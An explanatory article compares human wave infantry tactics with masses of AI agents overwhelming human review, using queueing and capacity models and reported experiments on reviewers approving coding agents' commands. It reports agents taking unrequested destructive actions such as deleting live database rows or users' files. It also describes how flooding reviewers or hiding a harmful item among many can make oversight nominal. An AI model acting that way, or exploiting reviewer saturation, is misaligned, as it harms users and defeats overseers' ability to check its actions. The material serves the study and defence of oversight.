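# Can Masses of AI Agents Overwhelm Human Review? The Human Wave Comparison and the Defences

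## What was the logic of the human wave attack, and what would its AI counterpart be?

A human wave attack is an infantry assault in which a dense mass of soldiers rushes a defended position across open ground, in the hope that there are too many of them for the defenders to stop. Observers have applied the term, not always correctly, to battles from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the present war in Ukraine. Since the mid-2020s a similar question about numbers has come up in offices, software projects and scientific journals. AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) can produce code, papers and security reports faster than people can read them, and many of the institutions that receive this work still rely on a person to check it. Understanding how the original tactic worked, and when it failed, makes it easier to judge whether enough agents could get past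 those people.

Edward O'Dowd's *Chinese Military Strategy in the Third Indochina War*, about the 1979 war between China and Vietnam, defines the human wave attack narrowly as a frontal assault by densely concentrated infantry who make no attempt to shield or mask their movement. Soldiers distinguish cover, which stops bullets (a wall, a ditch), from concealment, which only hides them (darkness, smoke, a hedge). Using either one well takes time and training. A human wave gives up cover and concealment in exchange for numbers and speed. It aims to bring so many people into close range that the shock makes the defenders break or fall back. The attackers have to keep running, but their training hardly matters once the fighting is hand to hand. The tactic has therefore suited armies that were short of firepower and skill but could inspire or coerce their soldiers.

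### Aimed fire and area fire

The case for attacking in large numbers rests on arithmetic. Suppose the defenders pick out attackers one at a time and can stop r of them per second. The attackers take d/v seconds to cross open ground of width d at speed v, so the defenders stop r × d / v attackers in all.

Suppose the defenders can stop 2 attackers per second, and the attackers must cross 300 metres of ground at 3 metres per second. The crossing takes 100 seconds, so the defenders can stop up to 200 attackers. If 150 set out, none arrive, but if 500 set out, 300 do.

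The formula does not include the size of the attack, which makes the tactic tempting. The first 200 men a commander sends only add to the dead, but after that each extra man means one more gets across. The risk to each man also falls as the crowd grows, from 40% in a rush of 500 to 10% in a rush of 2,000. Speed helps too, since attackers who ran twice as fast would lose only 100 men.

Timing matters just as much. If the same 500 men attack in five groups of 100, with a pause after each, the defenders stop all of them, because each group is small enough to stop in one crossing.

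Artillery and sweeping machine-gun fire work differently. The gunners fire at an area and hit whoever is in it, so each attacker faces a constant risk however many others are attacking. If that risk is 2% per second, the share of attackers not yet hit after t seconds is e^(−0.02t). After 100 seconds it is e^(−2), or about 13.5%, so about 68 of 500 attackers arrive.

| Attackers who set out | Arrive against aimed fire | Arrive against area fire |
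|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 20 |
| 500 | 300 | 68 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 271 |

Aimed fire gives complete protection against a small attack but very little against a huge one. Area fire always lets some attackers through, but it remains effective however large the attack is. With these values, aimed fire stops more attackers than area fire when fewer than about 231 set out, and area fire stops more above that number. A commander who wants 300 men to survive the area fire has to send roughly 2,200.

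Real defences mix the two, and the calculations leave out a lot. They assume that the defenders never run short of ammunition, never shoot twice at the same man, and keep their nerve while a crowd runs at them. A human wave attack is meant to make the defenders lose their nerve.

### Lanchester's laws

Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, gave both kinds of fire a mathematical form. Frederick Lanchester was an English engineer, and the book collects articles that he published in a technical journal in the first months of the First World War. Write A for the number of attackers, D for the number of defenders, and k for the effectiveness of one defender. Under aimed fire, the attackers' losses depend only on how many defenders are shooting:

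dA/dt = −kD

Under fire into an area, they also depend on how many attackers are standing in it:

dA/dt = −kAD

*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets out both systems, each with a matching equation for the other army's losses. The examples above use only the equations for the attackers' losses and assume that the defenders lose nobody during the charge, because men shoot little while running flat out. With D constant, the aimed-fire equation gives a steady loss of 2 men per second, and the area-fire equation gives the exponential decline.

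Lanchester's best-known result applies when both sides use aimed fire. Suppose A attackers face D defenders, and let a and k be the effectiveness of each attacker and each defender. Then dD/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −kD. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − kD² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger term wins. A side's strength is therefore proportional to the effectiveness of each soldier and to the square of its numbers. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a force with twice the numbers, which beats a force whose members are each three times as effective because two squared is more than three. But the smaller force wins with nearly 60% of its strength left if it can split its enemy into halves and fight them one after the other. Under area fire on both sides, strength is proportional to numbers rather than their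 square.

Together, the two laws come close to a theory of the human wave. Lanchester imagined 1,200 riflemen facing 100 machine-gunners, each as effective as sixteen riflemen. At long range both sides can only fire at an area, so the comparison is 1,200 against 1,600, and the riflemen lose. But if they advance until every man on both sides is an individual target, and half of them die on the way, the comparison becomes 600² × 1 against 100² × 16, or 360,000 against 160,000. The riflemen now win, and by the same equations about 447 of them survive. They could lose almost 800 men during the advance and still win. Lanchester found it surprising that a weapon as deadly as the machine gun could make it "imperative, and at all costs, to come to close range".

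There are reasons to be cautious about this theory. MacKay notes that when a few very effective defenders face an enormous crowd, the crowd cannot use all its weapons at once, while the defenders easily find targets. The crowd's strength may then grow only in proportion to its numbers, not to their square, at least in the early stages, and a defence that should lose under the square law can hold for some time. The equations have also fitted real battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes rather poorly, and MacKay considers a generalised version, with exponents fitted to the data, of little use for predicting any particular battle. The equations are better for identifying the conditions that favour numbers. The attackers need to arrive together, spend little time exposed, and face defenders who can deal with only one target at a time.

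### A success and a failure

In June 1900 an international column of about 2,000 troops was trying to reach Beijing by rail. At Langfang, on 11 and 14 June, Boxers carrying only swords and spears charged its rifles and machine guns head on, while others tore up the railway behind it. The column gave up and retreated. The charges put the defenders under severe strain, but the victory was not due to numbers alone. General Dong Fuxiang's trained and better-armed soldiers, who were fighting alongside the Boxers, inflicted most of the foreign losses.

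The North Korean troops whom Russia sent into its Kursk region in late 2024 fared much worse. John Kirby, then spokesman for the US National Security Council, described their first assaults on Ukrainian positions as human waves and said more than 1,000 were killed or wounded in a single week. That figure comes from a government that was arming Ukraine, but later estimates put the dead for the whole campaign at 2,300 to 3,000. The North Koreans then changed their doctrine and adopted small-unit tactics.

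Japan's experience suggests that the success of a human wave attack depends on how many attackers the defenders can stop per second. Japanese infantry charges often succeeded in China, against less disciplined troops with few automatic weapons. In the Pacific, Japanese soldiers were just as willing to charge, but the American positions had machine guns, mortars and semi-automatic rifles, and the attackers usually suffered crippling losses for little gain.

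### What happened in Korea

The Korean War did much to make the phrase "human wave" famous, but the phrase mostly misdescribes how Chinese troops attacked there. Roy Appleman, a US Army historian, observed that journalists and officials used it to suggest overwhelming numbers of Chinese attacking on a broad front. American servicemen joked about it, asking, "How many hordes are there in a Chinese platoon?" S. L. A. Marshall, whose *Commentary on Infantry Operations and Weapons Usage in Korea* covers the winter of 1950–51, complained that the press used the word "mass" indiscriminately, when Chinese troops rarely attacked in dense formations.

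The Chinese actually used the "short attack". Three men made up a fireteam, and three fireteams made up a squad. At night, many teams crawled towards the weakest point of the defences, on a narrow front, and tried to get within grenade range unnoticed. Then they attacked suddenly. If the first teams failed, others came up behind them and struck the same point until it gave way. The main force then moved through the gap to attack the defenders from the rear.

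Getting close unseen appealed to attackers because it shortened their time under aimed fire. A platoon of 50 that ran the full 300 metres in the earlier example would lose everybody. If the same platoon crawled unseen to within 30 metres, it would be under fire for only ten seconds, lose 20 men, and get 30 into the trench. Concealment also changes the kind of fire the defenders can use. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a mixed form of combat in which the attacker fires into an area and the defender can aim. Darkness tended to reverse those roles, so the attackers could aim while the defenders had to fire at the hillside in general.

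The battle of Sudong, on the night of 2 November 1950, shows how the legend of the human wave could grow. The Marine Corps Association's *Battle Study Package* on the Chosin Reservoir campaign describes the Chinese attack as coming in "human waves". A Chinese regimental commander sent one battalion along each of the two ridges bordering a valley held by US Marines. The soldiers wore rubber-soled shoes and came down the slopes quietly. They fought at close range with grenades and submachine guns where they met resistance, and ran through any gaps to the low ground. Around midnight one Marine battalion reported two enemy battalions on its left flank. The report probably came from its Company E, but an officer of that company later doubted that either probe against it had involved more than about 20 men.

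The popular picture has some basis. A history reposted by the website Weapons and Warfare argues that the Chinese regularly massed their infantry, though rarely in human waves, because they lacked the firepower to pin an enemy down in any other way. Their communications were also primitive. Telephones reached battalions and occasionally companies, and below that officers relied on runners, bugles and whistles. An attacking battalion often kept going until it ran out of ammunition, even when it was plainly hitting the strongest part of the line. Small teams arriving one after another at the same spot must have looked much like a wave to the men in the trench.

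China's army had dropped the short attack by 1953 but revived it before the 1979 war with Vietnam, this time with more firepower than its opponent. O'Dowd blames Maoist ideology for the results. One division of more than 12,500 men, with almost 1,300 cadres (leaders), had to promote 243 soldiers on the firing line to replace casualties.

### From mass assaults to infiltration in Ukraine

Russia's tactics in Ukraine have changed in a similar way in only a few years. Russian soldiers call the frontal assaults of the war's earlier years "meat storms". By September 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, was describing groups of four to six soldiers whose task was to slip through the defences, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. In May 2026 the British newspaper The Telegraph wrote that Russia had almost completely abandoned mass assaults in favour of groups of two to four, according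 to a summary in Charter 97's *Ukraine Has Forced Russia To Change Tactics It Has Fought For Centuries* (2026).

The main reason is drones, which watch the front line constantly and reveal a large formation almost as soon as it gathers, according to UNN's *Russia changes war tactics and shifts to covert infiltration by small groups*, which also draws on The Telegraph. Drones have also made the ground that attackers must cross much wider. DW's *How Ukraine's war effort against Russia has evolved* (2026) describes a "kill zone" up to 20 kilometres deep that no vehicle can safely enter. A person walking at one metre per second would need more than five and a half hours to cross 20 kilometres. In that time, defenders who stopped only one attacker a minute would stop about 330. A crowd gains little from its size against this kind of defence, and attackers do better by reducing how often the defenders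 find someone to shoot at.

It is less clear how well infiltration works. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian officer* estimated that 60 to 70% of infiltrators die before they reach the line of contact. This is one officer's estimate, from one side of the war, but at that rate about one soldier from a team of three would reach the line. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* calculated that Russian forces gained 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, excluding areas they had only infiltrated, compared with 9.76 in the same months of 2025.

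Meduza's *Russia and Ukraine are sending assault groups deep behind enemy lines* (2026) reported that by August small groups from both armies were now getting kilometres behind the line, sometimes more than ten. They needed few supplies, threatened drone operators, and left the two armies so mixed that nobody could reliably tell who held certain villages. Meduza credited the tactic with restarting a Russian advance on the town of Orikhiv that had stalled for months. So even when most attackers fail to get through, the few who do can matter a great deal.

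### Agents, reviewers and what counts as a breach

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. On its own, it can only produce text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result, choose a next step and carry on until the task is finished. An agent asked to fix a software bug might read the code, edit several files, run the tests and submit a pull request, which is a proposed change that one of the project's maintainers must accept before it is merged. Once one agent works, the user can add another by starting a copy and paying for the computing time, without having to recruit or train it.

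In a review, a person examines an item, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to refuse or reverse it. Reviewers include a maintainer reading a pull request, a referee reading a scientific paper, an analyst checking a security alert, and a user deciding whether to let an agent delete files. Their work is very different, but each item takes some of their time, and their time is limited.

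In the AI version of the human wave, agents replace soldiers and reviewer hours replace defensive fire. A breach occurs when an item takes effect without anyone having examined it. A reviewer who reads items one by one is like a rifleman using aimed fire, and can get through only so many in a day, however many are waiting. A team's available hours and the time each item needs determine the volume at which it falls behind. Automatic checks, such as a spam filter or a program that scans code for known flaws, are closer to area fire because they cover every item but miss some of the bad ones. If the volume grows tenfold and the mix of items stays the same, a filter may still miss the same share, but that share will contain ten times as many bad items.

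Reviewers under pressure may begin to approve items they have barely looked at, much as defenders under attack may break and run. This nominal review leaves a signature on the record but still lets the item through, so it counts as a breach.

In Korea and Ukraine, the most successful attackers combined repetition with concealment, and a defender watching only for a crowd would have missed them. A reviewer likewise has to worry about both how many items arrive and how hard it is to tell a bad one from the rest. Soldiers usually had to give up numbers to gain concealment, or concealment to gain numbers. It is not obvious that agents do, and this is one of several places where the comparison with infantry is weak.

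A flood of agent activity can come from three sources, not all of them hostile, and they call for different responses.

A hostile flood most closely resembles the military original. An attacker sends many items to exhaust the reviewers, to hide one harmful item among many harmless ones, or to keep a security team busy while something happens elsewhere. The attacker can choose the moment, watch how the defence reacts and adjust, as a commander would, and does not care whether most of the items fail.

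Many well-meaning users acting separately can put the same load on a reviewer. For example, a thousand people might each ask an agent to improve a free software project they like, and each submit one change that seems reasonable. None of them sees the total, but the maintainers, who may be a handful of volunteers, have to review all of it. Nobody is trying to get past the review, and most of the senders would probably hold back if they knew how long the queue was. But the maintainers have no single party to negotiate with, and refusing a contribution means turning away a person who meant to help.

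The third source is an organisation's own agents. A company sets agents to work on its code, customer requests or network, and asks its employees to approve what they do. In principle this volume is the easiest to control, since the company that employs the reviewers also decides how many agents to run. But it has a strong reason to run more agents, because it wants their output and the reviewers slow that output down.

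## At what volume does human review fall behind?

A review team falls behind when the items it receives need more hours than its reviewers have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as a condition that must hold if people are to examine every item properly:

V × L ≤ C

A review team reaches saturation when the reviewer hours needed for incoming items stay above the hours available, that is, when V × L stays above C. V is the volume, the number of items that arrive for review in a given period. L is the per-item load, the reviewer hours that one item needs. C is the review capacity, the reviewer hours available in the same period.

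Both L and C depend on how deep the review has to be. Checking that a code change runs takes a maintainer much less time than looking for hidden security flaws, so the same team can have ample capacity for the first task and far too little for the second. The hours add up quickly when the standard is high. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses three hours as a working figure for one review of a machine-learning paper. Papers submitted to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had received 125,048 reviews by early November 2026, which at three hours each is about 188 years of full-time work.

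Naito divides the work each item requires into sorting, judging and responding. Sorting means working out what kind of statement an item makes, and therefore which standard applies to it. A reported fact has to be true, for example, while an inference has to be plausible. Naito calls this step "triage", though that word more often means deciding what to look at first. Judging means applying the standard. Responding means doing whatever has to follow, such as writing a reasoned rejection or a software patch.

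More accurate AI would not shrink all three. Judging may get quicker, though partly because people check less carefully when errors are rare. Responding may take more time in total, since dismissing a worthless bug report takes a minute but fixing a real bug may take a day. Sorting may also become harder. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an argument that good presentation is a less useful early sign of quality when fluent writing is easy to produce. Naito expects reviewers to need more time when they cannot tell where a text came from, but knows of no measurement of the effect.

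### A backlog in numbers

Suppose five reviewers each spend six hours a day on review, and each item takes half an hour. Together they can handle 60 items a day. If 80 items arrive every day, the backlog grows by 20 items a day. After 30 days it reaches 600 items, so a new item will wait ten days if the reviewers take items in order.

The same happens if only 60 items arrive but each takes 40 minutes instead of 30. The work again needs 40 hours a day, but a manager who counted only items would see no change.

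A backlog can also outlast the surge that caused it. If arrivals fell back to 60 a day, the reviewers would have no spare time to clear the 600 waiting items. At 50 a day, they would need 60 days to clear a backlog that had built up in 30.

In an essay on what he calls the AI asymmetry problem, Monperrus argues that review only works when the producer and the reviewer operate at similar speeds. He concludes that people should not check code written by language models, because a model can write as much in seconds as a careful developer writes in a day. But V × L ≤ C depends on how many items are sent for review, not on how fast an agent writes them. A very fast agent that submits one item a day adds only that item to the daily volume.

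### Why delays start before the limit

Long delays begin before a team reaches its capacity, because items do not arrive at even intervals. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which treats the whole team as one reviewer who can finish μ items a day on average, while λ items arrive. The mean time from an item's arrival to the decision on it is then

1/(μ − λ) days.

With μ = 60, an item takes a sixth of a day on average when 54 arrive per day, and a whole day when 59 arrive. A 9% rise in arrivals therefore makes the delay six times as long. Whenever several items arrive close together, a short queue forms, and the team can clear it only with its spare capacity, μ − λ. That capacity falls from six items a day to one as arrivals rise from 54 to 59.

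Five people who each take half an hour per item are not quite the same as one person who takes six minutes. A version of the model with several reviewers gives longer times when the team is quiet and similar times when it is busy:

| Arrivals per day | Capacity in use | Mean time, one fast reviewer | Mean time, five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 12 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
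| 54 | 90% | 1 hour | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 2 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 6 hours (one working day) | 6 hours 15 minutes |

Both versions assume that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few very long ones), that no item leaves the queue unreviewed, and that reviewers do not speed up when the queue grows. The results are long-run averages, and at 59 arrivals a day the queue might take months to settle at its average. Agents can easily violate the assumption of independent arrivals. If one user starts a hundred agents at nine o'clock, their work may all arrive before lunch, and the delays will be longer than those in the table.

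Uneven review times matter as well. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the mean wait before review begins is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × the mean time per item.

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c² measures how much the time per item varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). In one of their examples, a task takes an hour on average by hand. With AI help it takes half an hour of checking, but in 15% of cases an error slips through and leads to a long repair, which brings the average to 51 minutes. AI saves time on the average task, but the queue can still get longer. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The queue is shorter with AI only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, because the team working by hand is then close to its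 limit.

For some kinds of review, even an hour is too long. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies the model with several reviewers to agents that must ask a person before taking certain actions. The test is whether the wait is shorter than the time in which somebody could still undo the action, and a team with spare capacity can fail it. In one example, an agent needs approval to place an order worth €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody answers within ten minutes. At 54 requests a day, the five reviewers in the table would miss that deadline for a large share of the requests.

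### Growing load against a growing team

The examples so far hold the volume steady. Naito's Proposition 1 asks how long a team with spare capacity can stay ahead of a load that keeps growing. Let the total load V × L start at W₀ and grow by a fixed percentage g each year, while capacity starts at C₀ and grows by the same amount every year, a fraction a of its starting value:

load after t years = W₀(1 + g)^t

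capacity after t years = C₀(1 + at)

Let s = C₀/W₀ be the ratio of capacity to load at the start, with s greater than 1. The load passes capacity when

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at).

The proposition is that this always happens in finite time if g is above zero, however large s and a are. The proof takes logarithms of both sides. The left side becomes t × ln(1 + g), a rising straight line, while the right side becomes ln(s) + ln(1 + at), a curve that rises more and more slowly. The line starts below the curve, so it must cross it exactly once.

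A review team with twice the capacity it needs falls behind after 2.6 years if its load grows by 30% a year and it hires no one. If it adds a tenth of its original staff every year, it falls behind after 3.9 years.

Doubling the team at the start, with no further hiring, would delay the point at which review falls behind by only 2.6 years, because a load growing at 30% a year doubles in that time. A permanent 95% cut in the load would only delay it by 11.4 years. Naito argues that measures like these change the level of load or capacity but not the growth rate.

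Slowing the growth can gain far more time. With no hiring, a fall in the growth rate from g to g′ multiplies the time before review falls behind by ln(1 + g)/ln(1 + g′). If growth dropped from 30% to 5%, the team in the example would keep up for 14.2 years instead of 2.6, and if growth stopped it would never fall behind. This is the argument for limiting what enters review, and Naito proposes a scheme for doing so.

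A smaller slowdown can help less than hiring, though. Halving the growth rate to 15% would give this team 2.3 more years, slightly less than doubling its staff would. A team with ten times the capacity it needed would gain 7.7 years from the same change, because it would have longer to benefit. Slower growth would not clear the backlog of a team that is already behind.

If review capacity also grows by a percentage each year, a team that starts with enough capacity never falls behind as long as its capacity grows at least as fast as the load. If capacity grows more slowly, the team still falls behind eventually, and the gap between the two rates determines when. For example, a team that starts with twice the capacity it needs and grows by 20% a year falls behind after 8.7 years if the load grows by 30% a year.

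### Do the premises hold?

Naito calls V × L ≤ C an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the years above are not forecasts. In Naito's simulations, the load exceeds capacity after a median of five years if institutions rely only on strengthening review. But the simulations assume that the per-item load grows by 10 to 40% a year, and Naito acknowledges there is no direct evidence for this.

Naito also limits the argument to settings where mistakes can do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish that an item is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone may submit items. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit. A hospital whose own staff use AI to help with diagnosis does not, because the number of patients limits the number of items. A company that runs its own agents does not fit well either, since it can stop them.

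There is good evidence that volume can grow by a percentage each year, but the percentage is not stable. Contaldi (2026) found that submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, grew by about 9% a year for three decades. In the first nine months of 2026, they were 30% higher than a year earlier. Monthly submissions in mathematics roughly doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, from 3,945 to 8,203 (excluding papers also listed under computer science). At 9% growth, doubling a team's capacity would be enough for eight years, so a plan based on the old trend would have been badly wrong. Growth this fast cannot continue for ever, but review falls behind as soon as the load exceeds capacity.

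The premise that capacity grows by a fixed amount each year is weaker. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026 the number of papers reviewed at ICLR rose from 1,565 to 19,474, or about 43% a year, while the number of reviews rose from 4,764 to 75,859, or about 49% a year. Capacity, at least when counted in reviews, kept up with the load, partly because from 2025 the conference required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, so more papers meant more reviewers.

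*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that ICLR submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, while the list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh each paper's reviews and help decide on it, rose by only 31.9%, so submissions per area chair went from 11.6 to 14.1. A team can have plenty of people for one stage of review and too few for the next, so V × L ≤ C has to hold at every stage.

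In the 2027 round, even the number of reviews stopped keeping pace with submissions. Submissions rose by 115% to 40,458, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, and by early November each paper had 3.09 reviews on average, down from about four in earlier years. Compulsory reviewing makes capacity grow with volume only if new papers bring in new people who can judge them, and an author who uses agents to write five papers instead of one is still only one reviewer.

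Mechanical checks change the picture more than hiring does. Gan supposes that programs can do a share m of the checking at any volume, and that people have to do the rest. In the notation used here, once the human part exceeds capacity, the share of checking that gets done is

m + (1 − m) × C/(V × L),

where L counts only the human part of the work. If programs can do 20% and people have half the hours they need, 60% of the checking gets done. If the volume then doubles, the figure falls to 40%. If programs can do all of it, the volume makes no difference. AI reviewers might have a similar effect if they were reliable enough, because their number can grow as fast as the number of agents.

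The checks that programs can do may not be the ones that take people the most time. In the model presented in *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026), automated screening can catch flawed papers, but correct but unimportant papers pass and still need a person's judgment. If agents mostly produce such papers, a program that finds errors will do little to relieve reviewers.

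### Longer queues and thinner reviews

A saturated team can let the queue grow or spend less time on each item. In the backlog example, the five reviewers could review all 80 items every day and have no queue if they spent 22.5 minutes on each instead of 30.

When a queue grows, reviewers can still review each item as thoroughly as before, but items wait longer. Everyone can see the delay because the people waiting complain and the manager can count the items. If an item has no effect until somebody approves it, nothing harmful gets through while it waits. A queue also discourages some people from sending more.

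But many institutions cannot let the queue grow. A conference has a fixed date, and a security alert loses its value within hours. When reviewers hurry instead, the usual figures look better. The team in the example now completes 80 items a day instead of 60, with no backlog. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito describes such an institution as appearing to function from the outside while it produces formal approvals. Naito's earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), argued that oversight becomes nominal once AI output arrives faster than people can process it.

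Even the number of errors reviewers catch can be falsely reassuring. Suppose one item in ten is harmful, and reviewers who spend half an hour on each item catch 90% of the harmful ones. With 60 items a day, the team catches 5.4 harmful items and misses 0.6. Now suppose the load rises to 80 items, which leaves 22.5 minutes for each, and the reviewers catch only 70%. They catch 5.6 a day and miss 2.4. The detection rates are invented, but they show how misses can quadruple while catches rise slightly. The manager sees only the catches, and may not learn of the misses until they cause damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly warns that human scrutiny of agents can fail long before any visible accident.

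Reviewers do not have to be lazy for this to happen. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a sensible reviewer would do when every minute spent on one item delays all the others. The reviewer should examine an item only if its apparent chance of containing an error is above

θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of the delay caused by spending more time on review, κ measures how quickly review finds errors, and K is the loss if an error escapes. As the queue gets busier, θ rises and more items go through unread. In one of their examples, risky items become more common while the number of arrivals stays the same. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so an item with a 30% chance of error now passes without any review. The team is busy only 62% of the time, and its workload would give no hint of a problem.

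It is also hard to show in practice that reviews have become less thorough. At ICLR, the number of reviews per paper stayed near four from 2021 to 2026, so the count alone showed no strain. Gan also measured review length, which fell from an average of 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. The drop might mean that reviewers were taking less care, but the average had been only 404 words in 2019, and a short review can be good.

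Hurried review may also increase the load. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which less reliable decisions encourage people to submit weaker papers, since these now have a better chance of acceptance. The extra papers leave reviewers less time for each one, which makes their decisions even less reliable. Naito's proposition omits this effect because it treats the growth of the load as independent of review quality. Where the feedback is strong, a team that hurries to keep its queue short could fall behind sooner than the proposition predicts.

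## Do reviewers judge worse when they have more to review?

The hurried reviewers in the earlier example caught 70% of harmful items instead of 90%, but those rates were illustrative. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in which 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve a coding agent's actions. They stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and testers who had already answered many requests did even worse.

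More work can harm judgment even when reviewers have time for every item, because it lengthens their sessions and, if most of the extra items are harmless, makes the harmful ones rarer. People also tend to stop checking a system that has usually been right. Psychologists were studying these effects long before AI agents existed.

### Anthropic's experiment

Claude Code is a coding agent that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before many of these actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic ran the experiment to find out whether auto mode was at least as safe as asking people.

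The testers were professionals whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

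Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% even early in the session.

The test conditions may have made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 30.8% said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. On the other hand, people might take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

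The 17% and 5% figures behind the measured decline come from different people, because each tester met only one dangerous command. Someone who gets through 50 prompts may be a fast clicker who would have missed the command at the start too. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, just before making it the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for modest bias to explain, but it applies to one set of obviously dangerous commands, and the classifier's record in other tests is more mixed.

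### What users do outside the laboratory

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The two rates do not measure the same thing, since a user may reject a plan over taste, but they suggest that people engage more with one large decision than with a long series of small ones.

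Many users avoid the small decisions. By June 2026, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred under each mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates for all sessions must be different. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Still,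 the sessions came from real projects, where mistakes had consequences, and the result is consistent with the experiment's.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31 cases the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

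### Why attention falls during a long watch

In 1943 the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory version of the task that he built. Observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

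Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging observers to pay close attention had no effect, so companies may not reduce careless approvals by reminding reviewers to be careful.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, the amount of evidence the observer wants before reporting one. An observer whose sensitivity falls finds it harder to recognise a target. One whose criterion becomes stricter may recognise targets as well as before but reports fewer of them, and also raises fewer false alarms. The usual measure of sensitivity is

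d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose that Anthropic's testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session. With a hit rate of 17%, d′ would be 0.93. If they still refused 3% of harmless commands when their hit rate was 5%, d′ would have fallen to 0.24, and they would hardly be telling dangerous commands from safe ones. But if they now refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, d′ would still be 0.93. They would be just as able to recognise danger and simply less willing to say no.

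Anthropic did not publish the testers' false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether the testers became less able to see the danger or more reluctant to refuse. Making refusal quicker or less disruptive might help people who still see the danger but are reluctant to refuse, but it would not help people who can no longer see it. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop looking for part of the time. Hits and false alarms then both fall, and the results can look like a mixture of the other two causes.

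A person approving commands has to respond to every permission prompt, whereas Mackworth's observers mostly had nothing to do. In that respect the task is closer to searching a series of X-ray images, where the searcher has to give an answer for each one.

### Why rare problems are easy to miss

People searching for targets miss a larger share of them when they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

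This means that added volume can weaken review even when reviewers have enough time. Suppose a reviewer receives ten items a day, five of them harmful. If 490 harmless items are added, the number of harmful items stays the same, but their share falls from 50% to 1%. A team could hire enough people to keep V × L below C in the earlier capacity formula and still miss more harmful items than before. A flood with the same share of harmful items as before would not have this effect.

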